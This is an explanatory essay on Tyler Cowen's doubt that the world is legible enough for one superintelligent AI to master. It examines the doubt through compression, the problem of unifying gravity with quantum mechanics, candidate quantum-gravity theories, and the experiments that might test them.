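# Whether the world is legible enough for one superintelligent system to master it

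## What the claim says and what "legible" means

The world is legible to the degree that a reasoner can describe, explain or predict it in a form much shorter than the world itself. Forecasters of artificial intelligence often assume that the world is highly legible. They suppose that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out how the forces of nature fit together or how an economy will respond to a tax, and that one such system might eventually do all of this. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, questioned that assumption in January 2024, in a brief remark during a conversation about something else. Readers soon disagreed about what he meant.

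The conversation was an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about great economists, including Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), who argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people, some of it in a form they could not write down. Patel asked what Cowen expected of GPT-6 and GPT-7, future versions of what was then GPT-4. According to the corrected transcript of his answer that Cowen posted in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, he was not sure what the rising numbers meant, and thought the real gains might come from fitting models into people's work. He doubted that, after something like GPT-5.5, one could "turn up the dial on smarts" and have a model integrate general relativity and quantum mechanics. When Patel asked why not, Cowen replied that intelligence does not work that way, called this "a Hayekian point", and added that some of these problems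 may have no answer. "Like, maybe the universe isn't that legible," he said, and in that case GPT-11 "doesn't really make sense as a creature". Patel countered that billions of copies of a model might form a Hayekian order of their own.

About an hour later Cowen gave Patel a fuller version. He thought it would be odd if scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) just stopped working, but he saw a possible limit in what there is to know. Physics may have reached a frontier with no "final layer" behind it, in which case no training could make a system smart enough to find one, and "maybe a lot of the world is like that". Patel granted the possibility but thought that a fast-growing population of AIs would still get much further than human civilization would in the same time. Cowen agreed and said he expected big productivity gains. His doubt was about how much AI could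 ultimately learn, and he never took it to mean that AI would be useless within that limit.

Cowen returned to the example in 2026 on *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an episode of Sana's podcast hosted by the company's founder, Joel Hellermark, who asked whether a system with an IQ above 250 would give people much more than one at 180. Cowen answered that returns to intelligence diminish in many areas, though not all. He was "far from convinced" that advanced AI would produce a theory joining quantum mechanics to general relativity, but this time he gave a different reason, that important experimental data may be scarcer than intelligence. He also thought much of macroeconomics would remain a mystery. He called sciences that need no experiments "pretty uncapped", but doubted that simulation could replace experiment in most sciences within 20 or 30 years.

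In the 2024 version of the claim, the answer might not exist, whereas in the 2026 version it might exist but lack evidence, which a better telescope or particle collider could provide.

### The two theories and the machine

General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915. Matter and energy curve space and time, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path the curvature allows. Astronomers rely on the theory to study black holes and the expansion of the universe.

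Quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out mainly in the 1920s, describes matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. It gives probabilities for measurement results where older physics gave a single result, and it allows a particle to be in a combination of several states at once. A theory of quantum gravity would describe gravity and quantum matter consistently at all energies. Physicists have several candidate theories, but experiments have confirmed none.

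A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It need not be perfect, and it remains subject to physical law. A unified reasoner is a single system that holds the relevant knowledge of every field and place and reasons over all of it together. A system could be superintelligent without being a unified reasoner. For example, it could beat every expert at physics, law and chess and still not know what a particular shopkeeper knows about tomorrow's customers.

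### Legibility as compression

Imagine a table that gives the position in the sky of the seven planets other than Earth, for every night of a century. With two coordinates per planet it holds about 511,000 numbers. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation makes nearly all of them unnecessary. The law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To this one adds Newton's rule that force equals mass times acceleration, and then the mass, starting position and starting velocity of the Sun and the eight planets, which come to 63 numbers. From these a computer can regenerate the whole table to naked-eye accuracy. It can also extend the table to nights that nobody has observed, and this is why a compression of this kind counts as understanding and not merely as tidy storage. The fit is not quite perfect. Mercury's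 orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law implies, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

A record of a million fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly cannot be replaced by a much shorter description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), makes this exact. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. Few strings have short descriptions because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter than n, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten digits.

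Most subjects lie somewhere between the planets and the coins, and it is hard to tell where. The digits of π pass the usual tests for randomness, yet a short program prints them. No general procedure can compute K(x), so a failed search for a pattern does not prove that there is none. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician about Johannes Kepler's discovery of the laws of planetary motion, describes how checking a correct idea can take decades or even millennia, and how the better theory can make worse predictions in the meantime. An observer in 1550 could reasonably have concluded that the planets were less legible than they are. Similarly, a century of failure does not prove that quantum gravity has no answer, though the example of astronomy gives no positive reason to expect one.

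In the 2024 interview, Cowen also applied "legible" to institutions that outsiders can see into and to the inner workings of GPT-4, which its makers could not read. Neither use directly concerns whether nature has a short description.

### The argument and its gaps

Cowen never set the reasoning out in steps. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Extra intelligence improves on what people already know about a subject only where the subject has further structure that a reasoner could find and use.
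2. Some important subjects may have no such structure left, and the union of general relativity and quantum mechanics may be one of them.
3. In those subjects a much more intelligent system would do no better than a less intelligent one.
4. Subjects of this kind may make up a large part of the world.
5. Therefore a system many steps beyond today's, which masters the world by intelligence alone, may not be a coherent thing to expect.

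The argument depends most on the fourth premise, for which Cowen offered no estimate, only "maybe". That premise also doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, because a limit that applies equally to every reasoner does not stop one from being far ahead of another. If nobody can find a theory of quantum gravity because there is none, failing to find it doesn't put a superintelligence at a disadvantage to humans. The conclusion follows only if the best human performance is close to the limit across most of what matters, which needs evidence subject by subject.

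The second premise also covers at least five kinds of failure, and each counts against a unified reasoner only when combined with a further premise specific to it.

The simplest possibility is that no common theory exists. General relativity and quantum mechanics might each be right within a range, with no theory that covers both. This would be a problem for a single system only if reasoning about everything required a single theory of everything. One engineer can use one set of equations for a bridge and another for a circuit, and a machine could likewise hold two theories and know when to apply each.

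It is also possible that a theory exists but the evidence for it is missing, so that several incompatible theories fit the data equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Joy Buchanan, an economist who discussed the exchange in June 2024 on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, quoted a YouTube viewer who preferred this diagnosis to Cowen's. The viewer argued that the universe "has no trouble deciding how to behave", so a consistent theory must be possible, and that only data can pick the right one out of what may be infinitely many. The point about data is good, but definite behavior doesn't guarantee a usable theory. A string of coin tosses is perfectly definite and still has no short description, and nature could likewise behave consistently without following any rule that fits in a textbook.

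Missing evidence counts against a unified reasoner only if the reasoner could neither obtain that evidence nor learn more from the evidence it already has. Cowen himself seems to think much of it is obtainable. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that gathering data for AIs and running experiments would become two of the main kinds of human work, since so much of the world's data is not yet in any AI.

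Another kind of failure occurs when people know the rules completely but still cannot get the answer. An undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single procedure can answer correctly in every case. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step, so it can have a short description but no quick answer. Cowen touched on this in the Sana interview when Hellermark brought up the Millennium problems, seven famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize on each. Cowen thought AI would solve a lot of them, but that some may not be solvable. This failure matters for a unified reasoner only on the extra premise that the questions it cares about are of this kind and that it needs exact answers to all of them.

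A weather forecaster with the right equations and good instruments can still fail, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. The time this takes is the prediction horizon. It limits a unified reasoner only in tasks that depend on forecasts beyond it. For example, a pilot can land a plane by correcting course often, without predicting every gust.

Hayek himself was concerned with dispersed and tacit knowledge. Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of particular times, places and wants that many people hold in pieces and nobody can gather in one place. Tacit knowledge is what a person can use but cannot fully state. When Patel worried that no one mind understands how supply chains fit together, Cowen answered that this is inevitable "under all systems". Whether it stays inevitable depends on whether machines can codify such knowledge before it goes out of date.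 To codify knowledge is to turn it into a record or model that others can store, copy and use. Cowen did not claim to know whether machines can do this, and he said of what tacit knowledge means for an AI, "I don't think we understand yet".

Cowen called his whole doubt Hayekian, but the label fits well only for this last failure, scattered knowledge, which is a reason to prefer many minds to one. A missing theory, an undecidable problem or a chaotic atmosphere is as much an obstacle for a market or a scientific community as for a single machine, so none of these is a reason to expect one reasoner to do worse than many.

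### Two early readings

Buchanan's post also quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had interpreted Cowen's remark as "superintelligence denialism", the view that intelligence cannot meaningfully exceed the level of a generally smart human, except perhaps in speed. Mowshowitz connected the remark with Cowen's view that very intelligent people are overrated.

Mowshowitz's reading has some support. Cowen did say that he was unsure how much smarter a GPT-7 could get, and in the Sana interview he said that people who overrate IQ make mistakes in assessing AI. But his fuller statement in the 2024 interview was explicitly about the universe, and his later remarks do not fit Mowshowitz's reading well. At DeepMind in July 2026, Cowen said he was "completely willing to accept" very powerful AI and was no denialist, although he regarded it as a point on a continuum and doubted that artificial general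 intelligence was a well-defined concept. Two months later Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expected the benefits of AI to economic science to be "enormous". He may have changed his mind since 2024, as the models improved a great deal. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems that take leading physicists about a day each. That is evidence against a ceiling at the level of a merely smart human, but it does not address the doubt about the universe, because the physicists who supplied the problems already had the answers.

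Buchanan took the remark more literally, to mean that the universe is not legible "to our brand of intelligence", or at least to the kind that engineers train on human writing. This reading is closer to Cowen's words, but it adds a condition that Cowen did not state, since the universe might still be legible to another kind of intelligence. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, raised a similar worry about human language, which he considered the most important of the tools that extend human thought but also a horribly limited one.

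A theorem from the mathematics of compression provides a partial reply. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same string differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. So if a very large thing has a short description in an alien language, it also has a fairly short one in ours, provided the translator is not enormous. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that description, and a mind with unsuitable concepts might search for a very long time.

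In the Sana interview, Cowen named the physicist David Deutsch as an example of a very smart person who has not obviously worked out how the two theories fit together. Deutsch rejects the pessimism altogether, and insisted on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, that the universe is comprehensible.

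## Must gravity and quantum mechanics share one theory?

Contrary to what Cowen's example suggests, physicists have a working theory that combines gravity and quantum mechanics. It covers every energy an experiment has reached and gives definite predictions for the quantum behavior of gravity. It fails at the center of a black hole and in the first instants of the universe, and physicists have no theory for those cases.

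Physicists usually look for a new theory because they have observed something the old ones can't explain. Crowther (2025), in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, pointed out that they have sought a theory of quantum gravity mainly for theoretical and philosophical reasons instead.

### Where the theories conflict

In general relativity, every quantity, including the curvature of spacetime, has a definite value at every point. In quantum theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Gravity*, quantities such as an electron's position generally do not have definite values.

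Suppose a particle is in a superposition of two places a meter apart. Each place implies a different gravitational field. The simplest proposal leaves gravity classical and makes it respond to the average of what the matter might be doing:

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) ⟨T_μν⟩

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the angle brackets on the right mark the average energy and momentum of the quantum matter. For the particle in two places, the equation puts half the mass at each. But anyone who looks will find the whole particle in one of them, and the gravitational field would have to jump at that moment. Crowther thinks the equation may be a useful approximation but runs into serious trouble as an exact law.

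The theories also treat time differently. Quantum mechanics needs a clock outside the system. A physicist specifies the state of an atom at noon, and the Schrödinger equation gives its state one second later. In general relativity matter affects the rate at which time passes, so a clock at sea level runs slightly slower than one on a mountain, and nothing stands outside the universe to time it. When physicists apply the standard recipe for turning a classical theory into a quantum one to general relativity as a whole, they get the Wheeler–DeWitt equation,

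HΨ = 0

where Ψ is the quantum state of the universe and H is the operator that normally generates change over time. The zero on the right means that, in the words of the physicist Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, "nothing evolves".

This is the problem of time. One response is to let part of the universe serve as a clock for the rest. "The train leaves at noon" then describes a correlation between the train and the hands of the station clock, without referring to any outside time. Crowther lists other proposals that keep space without time, time without space, or neither, and physicists have not settled on one. The problem matters most where spacetime fluctuates strongly. Where gravity is weak, spacetime is nearly rigid and provides a good clock.

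### Why gravity keeps needing new constants

Most attempts to treat gravity like the other forces have run into a more technical obstacle. The strength of electromagnetism is a pure number, about 1/137, which changes only slightly with energy. For gravity the corresponding number between two particles of mass m is Gm²/ħc, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and c is the speed of light. In relativity all energy gravitates, so for fast particles one replaces m with E/c²:

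α_G = GE²/(ħc⁵) = (E/E_P)²

The Planck energy E_P is √(ħc⁵/G), or about 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV (a proton at rest has slightly less than 1 GeV). A single particle with this energy would carry roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of gasoline. At the Large Hadron Collider, where protons collide at 13,600 GeV, α_G is about 10⁻³⁰. At the Planck energy it reaches 1, and gravity is no longer weak. In *Quantum Gravity in Everyday Life*, Burgess (2003) derived the same pattern for collisions between gravitons, the quanta of gravity. The leading term grows as (E/E_P)² and the next as (E/E_P)⁴.

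Physicists calculate the outcome of a particle collision by adding a series of corrections to a first estimate. Many of these corrections involve loops, in which particles briefly appear and vanish, and the sum over loops of every energy is often infinite. In electromagnetism, the infinities have the same form as quantities already in the theory, such as the electron's mass and charge. Once physicists put in the measured values of those few quantities, the other predictions are finite. They call this procedure renormalization.

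It fails for gravity because of the units of Newton's constant. If one measures everything in powers of energy, G is one over an energy squared. Each extra loop brings another factor of G, so the infinity at that order must come with two more powers of energy to keep the units right, as *Ultraviolet Behavior of N=8 Supergravity* (2010) explains. Einstein's theory has no term of that form. Physicists have to add one, with a coefficient that only measurement can supply, and then do it again at the next order:

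L = R/(16πG) + c₁R² + c₂R_μνR^μν + c₃R³ + …

Here L is the Lagrangian, the expression from which a theory's equations follow, and R stands loosely for the curvature of spacetime. Each R counts as two powers of energy. The first term alone gives general relativity. Near the Planck energy all the terms can matter about equally, so making a prediction there would require measuring infinitely many constants.

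For about a decade, it seemed possible that gravity would avoid this problem. In 1974, Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed that pure gravity (gravitons without matter) has no infinity at one loop, because the terms that could carry one either have no effect or disappear when physicists redefine the field. With matter present, infinities appear even at one loop. In 1985, Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti found a two-loop infinity in pure gravity, proportional to the cube of the curvature, which Anton van de Ven later confirmed.

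The coefficient of that infinity contains the fraction 209/1440 in the notation of *Two-Loop Renormalization of Quantum Gravity Simplified* (Bern, Chi and colleagues, 2017). The number has little physical meaning, because it changes if one adds a type of field that carries no particles. Bern and colleagues noted that a contrived enough choice of such fields would even make it zero. That wouldn't rescue the theory, because the result would still depend on the energy scale at which one fixes the new constant. Such fields do not change the size of that dependence, so somebody would still have to measure the constant.

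Goroff and Sagnotti therefore established that the usual method, applied to Einstein's theory, needs at least one constant beyond Newton's. Physicists widely expect infinitely many more to appear at higher orders, but Goroff and Sagnotti did not show this. They also did not show that gravity has no quantum theory, since another method might succeed.

### Gravity as an effective theory

Burgess argued that quantum mechanics and general relativity work together for anything experimenters can reach, contrary to the common picture of physics as a "split brain" with one theory in each half and no communication between them. An effective theory gives reliable answers within a range of scales and none outside it, and physicists have long relied on such theories in nuclear physics and the study of solids. They include every term that the theory's symmetries allow, nearly all of which make almost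 no difference at low energy. Donoghue (2022), in *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory*, estimated that c₁ and c₂, the coefficients of two such terms for gravity, would have to exceed about 10⁶⁵ to noticeably change gravity at a distance of a millimeter.

The method also produces new predictions. For two slow-moving masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart, the potential energy is

V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) [1 + 3G(m₁ + m₂)/(rc²) + (41/10π) Għ/(r²c³)]

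The 1 in the brackets gives Newton's law. The next term is a correction from general relativity and contains no ħ. The last term is the quantum correction, which changes Newton's result by about 3.4 parts in 10⁷⁰ at one meter. At 10⁻¹⁵ meter, roughly the size of a proton, the change is 3.4 parts in 10⁴⁰. It becomes large only near the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meter, where Crowther notes that the low-energy theory breaks down.

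None of the unknown constants appears in the formula. They represent physics at very high energies, which acts only over very short distances, and they contribute to the potential only at r = 0. Gravitons have no mass and can travel any distance, so their loops produce a long-range effect that depends only on G, ħ and c.

Donoghue first derived the number in *General relativity as an effective field theory*, and other groups then published different values. In *Quantum Gravitational Corrections to the Nonrelativistic Scattering Potential of Two Masses*, Bjerrum-Bohr, Donoghue and Holstein traced part of the disagreement to an algebraic error in the original work and obtained 41/10π, which matched none of the earlier results. Donoghue later reported that two other methods give the same answer. The correction is far too small to observe, but any quantum theory of gravity that reduces to general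 relativity at low energy must reproduce it, whatever happens at the Planck scale. Physicists still use effective field theory this way, for example in *Constraining Regular Black Hole Models with the Effective Field Theory treatment* (2026), which compares such corrections with those from modified descriptions of black holes.

Astronomers observe objects that physicists need both theories to explain. In a white dwarf, which is a burnt-out star, the quantum behavior of electrons supplies the pressure that resists gravity. Crowther says the low-energy theory covers white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are good evidence that gravity and quantum matter work together as the theory implies, but they do not show that gravity itself is quantum, because physicists get the same answer when they treat the star's gravitational field as classical.

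Combining gravity with quantum mechanics also slightly changes Einstein's picture. According to Donoghue's review, photons and gravitons passing the same mass bend by slightly different angles, so no single curved geometry fits every particle exactly. Near the Planck energy, such effects become large and the approximations fail. Cowen's challenge to a future model is therefore limited to that region.

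### The options at high energy

Most researchers in the field want to quantize gravity. String theorists such as Edward Witten replace point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and one of the vibrations behaves as a graviton. Because a string is spread out, its interactions have no single point at which infinities can arise. This very probably makes the theory finite at all energies, though Crowther found no proof that it does. String theory is also meant to cover all the forces, whereas loop quantum gravity, which Carlo Rovelli and others developed, quantizes the geometry of spacetime and leaves the other forces alone. Oppenheim, while criticizing a November 2026 paper written with GPT-6 Astra, noted that the main open problem for loop quantum gravity has long been to recover general relativity for large objects. He has a rival theory, but this is a fair test for any candidate.

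A more conservative idea is that Einstein's theory looks unworkable as a quantum theory only because physicists expand it in small corrections. Steven Weinberg suggested in 1979 that the theory's constants might approach fixed values at very high energy, which could leave only a few of them free. Physicists call this asymptotic safety. *The Gravitational Two-Loop Counterterm is Asymptotically Safe* (2016) gives evidence that the term Goroff and Sagnotti found behaves this way and is an artifact of the expansion. The approach has other difficulties, including a risk that probabilities would stop adding up to one.

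In Jonathan Oppenheim's postquantum theory, gravity stays classical, but matter affects spacetime partly by chance. This randomness answers an old objection to classical gravity. If a particle in a superposition of two places had an exact classical gravitational field, measuring the field precisely would reveal where the particle was and destroy the superposition. Measuring a random field would reveal much less. Oppenheim has to modify both general relativity and quantum mechanics, and laboratory experiments might be able to test the resulting theory.

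Many physicists think gravity cannot be classical. In 1957 Richard Feynman imagined a ball one centimeter across that moves up or down depending on which of two counters a quantum particle enters. The ball ends up in a superposition, and its gravity can move a second ball. If quantum mechanics applies to every step, the gravitational field must be in a superposition too. Donoghue argued more formally that relativity, causality and the rule that probabilities add up to one together turn Newton's potential into an exchange of gravitons. An older review, *Prima Facie Questions in Quantum Gravity*, stated that no consistent theory with fully classical gravity was known. These arguments are strong if quantum mechanics holds unchanged for large masses, which Oppenheim and Roger Penrose both deny. Penrose expects gravity to alter quantum mechanics at the Planck scale.

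Gravity might also be emergent, a large-scale effect of something else. Ted Jacobson showed in 1995 that Einstein's equations follow from the assumptions that the entropy of a horizon is proportional to its area and that heat flowing across it obeys the ordinary first law of thermodynamics. The equations would then resemble those for sound in air, which work well but don't describe molecules, and quantizing them would be a mistake. The derivation doesn't identify what plays the role of the molecules, so it is a reason to look for a deeper theory but doesn't provide one.

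The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that there has to be a single theory. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argued that a patchwork of laws may govern nature, each true in its own kind of setting. Physicists mostly confirm their laws in arranged conditions such as vacuum chambers, and she saw no good reason to assume that the same laws hold everywhere else. Her example was a banknote blowing around a city square. Most physicists would say that mechanics fixes its path and that the details are merely too complicated to calculate. Cartwright replied that this belief goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has a model from mechanics that covers the case.

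Her view is the closest of these to Cowen's, and *Quantum gravity from general relativity* (2019) also allows that perhaps the world "just isn't amenable to scientific study in this way". But the success of effective theories counts somewhat against the stronger versions of her view. General relativity and quantum theory agree where both apply, and physicists can tell where they become unreliable, because the ratio E/E_P gives the size of the error to expect from leaving out quantum gravity. A patchwork view also has to account for the collapse of a star into a black hole, which carries matter from the domain of one law into a region where neither can be trusted, and where either some further law takes over or none does.

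Crowther distinguishes three possibilities: a final unified theory, an unending series of deeper theories, or a collection of separate theories with nothing beneath them. She expects that physicists would find the last distasteful and keep looking. She is probably right, but their distaste is not evidence about nature. She also notes that a theory of quantum gravity need not be final. Cowen moved from integrating gravity and quantum mechanics to the lack of a "final layer" as if they were the same question, but a model could integrate the two theories whether or not there were more layers below.

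### Does a consistent universe need a short law?

Joy Buchanan quoted a YouTube viewer who inferred that one theory of both gravity and quantum mechanics must be possible because the universe behaves in a definite way. The viewer also considered general relativity and quantum mechanics flatly inconsistent, which is too strong, since they work together well at low energies. The inference is still worth taking seriously for the energies at which they don't.

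Whatever happens at the center of a black hole presumably happens in only one way, so a complete record of it would be consistent. This implies that a description exists in the weakest sense, but, as with the coin tosses, it doesn't imply that a much shorter description of the same events exists.

Radioactivity shows the difference within a theory that physicists already accept. A short law gives the half-life of carbon-14, about 5,700 years, and accurately predicts how fast a large sample decays. No known law predicts when a particular nucleus will decay, and a list of the actual decay times has no known short description. Oppenheim's theory would put the same kind of randomness into spacetime, so the law might be short even though a description of the actual fluctuations could not be.

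Suppose the constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on each have a definite value in nature. If they all follow from a few numbers, as string theorists and supporters of asymptotic safety hope, then a short law exists. If they are independent of one another, the universe behaves just as consistently, but no finite list of constants would describe what it does near the Planck energy. The viewer's argument is compatible with both cases, and even in the first it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the few numbers.

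A better reason to expect a short law is that physicists have found so many. Newton used one law for falling apples and the orbit of the Moon. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described electricity, magnetism and light with one set of equations. A century later, physicists combined electromagnetism with the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. In a review, Donoghue writes the known particles and forces, including gravity, as a single line of mathematics that depends on about 26 measured constants. The basic laws are very legible up to the energies that experimenters have explored.

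The weak force is an especially encouraging precedent. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of it had the same defect as gravity. Its effective coupling grew with the square of the energy, and it needed new constants at every order. It worked well as an effective theory until physicists replaced it with the electroweak theory, which is short and renormalizable. Textbooks on string theory often present gravity as the next such case.

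This induction is weak, though, partly because people remember the unifications that worked. Einstein spent about three decades on a unified field theory without success. The simplest theory joining the electroweak and strong forces, proposed in 1974, predicted a rate of proton decay that experiments later ruled out. Some successes are also only partial, such as the electroweak theory, which still has two separate coupling constants. *Tabletop Experiments for Quantum Gravity Are Also Tests of the Interpretation* (2022) distinguishes reducing one theory to another from deriving both from something deeper. Past cases of one kind are not obviously evidence for the other.

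*The Internal and External Problems of String Theory* adds that even if only one consistent unified theory were possible, the unity of nature "could simply be wrong for our world", and that no amount of confirmation would finally exclude a patchwork. The second point also weakens the patchwork view, because a doubt that no evidence could remove is a poor guide to what physicists will find. The most serious weakness of the induction from past unifications is probably how far in energy it must extend. Fermi's theory was due to fail at a few hundred GeV, and experimenters could build machines that approached that energy. The Planck energy is about 10¹⁵ times higher than anything the Large Hadron Collider produces. Past unifications make it reasonable to look for a short law, but they are weak evidence that the pattern continues that far.

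## When evidence is missing, not intelligence

Even if a short law governs gravity at the Planck energy, and an AI wrote it down tomorrow along with several rivals, someone would still have to find out which one describes the universe. Cowen raised this difficulty in 2026 when he suggested that data might be scarcer than intelligence. Farmer (2026) argues in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity, and that an AI might add a better candidate, but that nobody has the experimental evidence to choose among them.

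### Why intelligence alone does not move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, shows exactly how underdetermination limits a reasoner when rival theories fit the evidence equally well. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the odds between the theories before the data arrive. The middle ratio compares how probable the data are under each theory. If the odds start at 3 to 1 for A, and the observed result had a probability of 80% under A and 20% under B, the odds rise to 12 to 1. If the result had a probability of 80% under both, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, no matter how many experiments of that kind are run.

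Nothing in the formula measures the reasoner's intelligence. A more intelligent reasoner could choose better starting odds, notice a case where A and B make different predictions, or think of a third theory. But these advantages don't help to separate A from B if the two make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed.

Physicists once had this problem with light. In 1905 Einstein explained the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, by supposing that light comes in particles. But *The elusive signatures of quantum gravity* (Aspelmeyer and Carney, 2026) points out that an ordinary light wave striking a metal with quantized electrons would produce the same effect. A half-silvered mirror with a detector on each side can distinguish the two theories, because a wave divides between the detectors, whereas a single photon reaches only one. John Clauser,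 Alain Aspect and others observed this in the 1970s and 1980s, about seventy years after Einstein's paper.

More often, two theories disagree by an amount too small to detect. Suppose theory A predicts N events in an experiment and theory B predicts N(1 + ε). The predictions differ by εN, while random scatter in the count is about √N, so the difference stands out only when N is larger than about 1/ε².

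At the Large Hadron Collider, the strength of gravity is only around 10⁻³⁰, so if ε is about that size, an experiment needs some 10⁶⁰ collisions. The collider produces roughly a billion a second, so this would take 10⁵¹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the leading quantum correction is the same in every quantum theory that reduces to general relativity, so measuring it wouldn't distinguish between them. Reaching the Planck energy, about 10¹⁵ times the collider's, would require a ring about 2,500 light-years around with today's magnets, compared with the collider's 27 kilometers.

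### Dyson's doubt about gravitons

The physicist Freeman Dyson suspected that evidence of single gravitons might be unobtainable even in principle. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Incompatible Worldviews Can Coexist*, he considered LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. Quantum uncertainty in the mirrors' positions limits its accuracy, and heavier mirrors reduce that uncertainty. But mirrors heavy enough to register a single graviton would attract each other so strongly that they would collapse into a black hole.

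Dyson then hypothesized that no conceivable apparatus could observe a single graviton. In that case, he wrote, theories of quantum gravity would be untestable and "scientifically meaningless", and classical and quantum physics could coexist without a unified theory. In the abstract of his lecture *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, he claimed a proof only for detectors of LIGO's design and left open whether two other kinds could work.

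One alternative is to wait for an atom to absorb a graviton. Rothman and Boughn (2006), in *Can Gravitons Be Detected?*, found that an idealized detector could detect one this way but that realistic physics made it impossible. An atom has a physical area of about 10⁻²⁰ square meters, but its effective target area for a passing graviton is only about 10⁻⁷⁰ square meters. Pikovski (2026) writes in *Demystifying graviton detection* that this approach would take a detector the size of Jupiter orbiting a neutron star.

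Pikovski and his group have a much smaller detector in mind, a solid bar that vibrates as a whole. The bar's target area is roughly

σ ≈ GωML²/c³

where M is its mass, L its length and ω the frequency of the wave. This can be about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the atom's. A bar of around a kilogram, cooled to about a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, could absorb one graviton from a merger of two neutron stars. LIGO would record the same wave, so experimenters could match the bar's jump in energy to it. Existing devices are still too small and cannot yet resolve such small jumps at the right frequencies, but these look like engineering problems, and Dyson's hypothesis now seems doubtful.

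A detection would still not prove that gravity is quantum. In *Graviton detection and the quantization of gravity*, Carney, Domcke and Rodd (2023) concluded that some existing detectors can already be sensitive to single gravitons, and separately asked whether a signal would show that the field is quantized. As with the photoelectric effect, a classical wave acting on a quantum bar could produce the same jumps. Pikovski replies that this explanation requires giving up conservation of energy in individual events. That is a good reason to consider the explanation unlikely at the outset, but it doesn't exclude it the way data could. The decisive test for light relied on efficient detectors, whereas Aspelmeyer and Carney estimate that a detector like LIGO absorbs only about one graviton in 10³⁰.

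The weakest step in Dyson's argument was inferring that quantum gravity is untestable because gravitons are undetectable. Gravity also acts between masses that emit no detectable waves, and physicists may be able to use that ordinary attraction to test quantum gravity.

### Entangling two masses through gravity

Two objects are entangled when you can't fully describe their joint quantum state by describing each one separately. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and independently Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed trying to entangle two small masses using only the gravity between them.

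The experimenters would put each mass in a superposition of a left and a right position, which makes four combinations: LL, LR, RL and RR. The distance d between the masses differs among them, and so does the gravitational energy. Over a time t, each combination acquires a quantum phase (a shift in its wave) of

φ = GM²t/(ħd)

If φ_LL + φ_RR equals φ_LR + φ_RL, one can assign a separate phase to each mass, and there is no entanglement. Otherwise the masses generally become entangled. For example, two masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilogram might have centers 40 micrometers apart, with each in a superposition 10 micrometers wide along the line between them. Gravity between them is extremely weak, but after one second the two sums differ by about 0.2 radians, which is large enough to matter.

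The inference to quantum gravity relies on a theorem that two parties who act only on their own systems and exchange only classical messages cannot create entanglement. A classical gravitational field that acts locally can carry only classical messages, so entanglement between the masses would rule out such a field.

Experimenters are far from doing this. In *White paper*, Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) call for masses of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴ kilogram, 30 to 50 micrometers apart, in superpositions 1 to 20 micrometers wide that survive for 0.1 to 1 second. Vibrations and shifting masses nearby, including movements of the ground, must disturb the particles' relative acceleration by well under 10⁻¹⁵ m/s² per √Hz. Aspelmeyer and Carney describe a sapphire resonator in which physicists have put 10¹⁷ atoms into a superposition only a few attometers wide, trillions of times less than the experiment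 needs. One of the smallest objects whose gravity anyone has measured is a 90-milligram gold sphere, which is about nine billion times too heavy for the experiment. Aspelmeyer and Carney think a direct test may be plausible within two decades.

Physicists have meanwhile argued about what a positive result would mean. Aziz and Howl (2025) objected in *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement* that the theorem treats matter too simply. In quantum field theory, matter is a field, and they calculated that short-lived disturbances in it could carry quantum information between the masses while gravity stayed classical. This effect would depend on the experiment's settings differently from the quantum-gravity signal, so a suitable design might distinguish the two.

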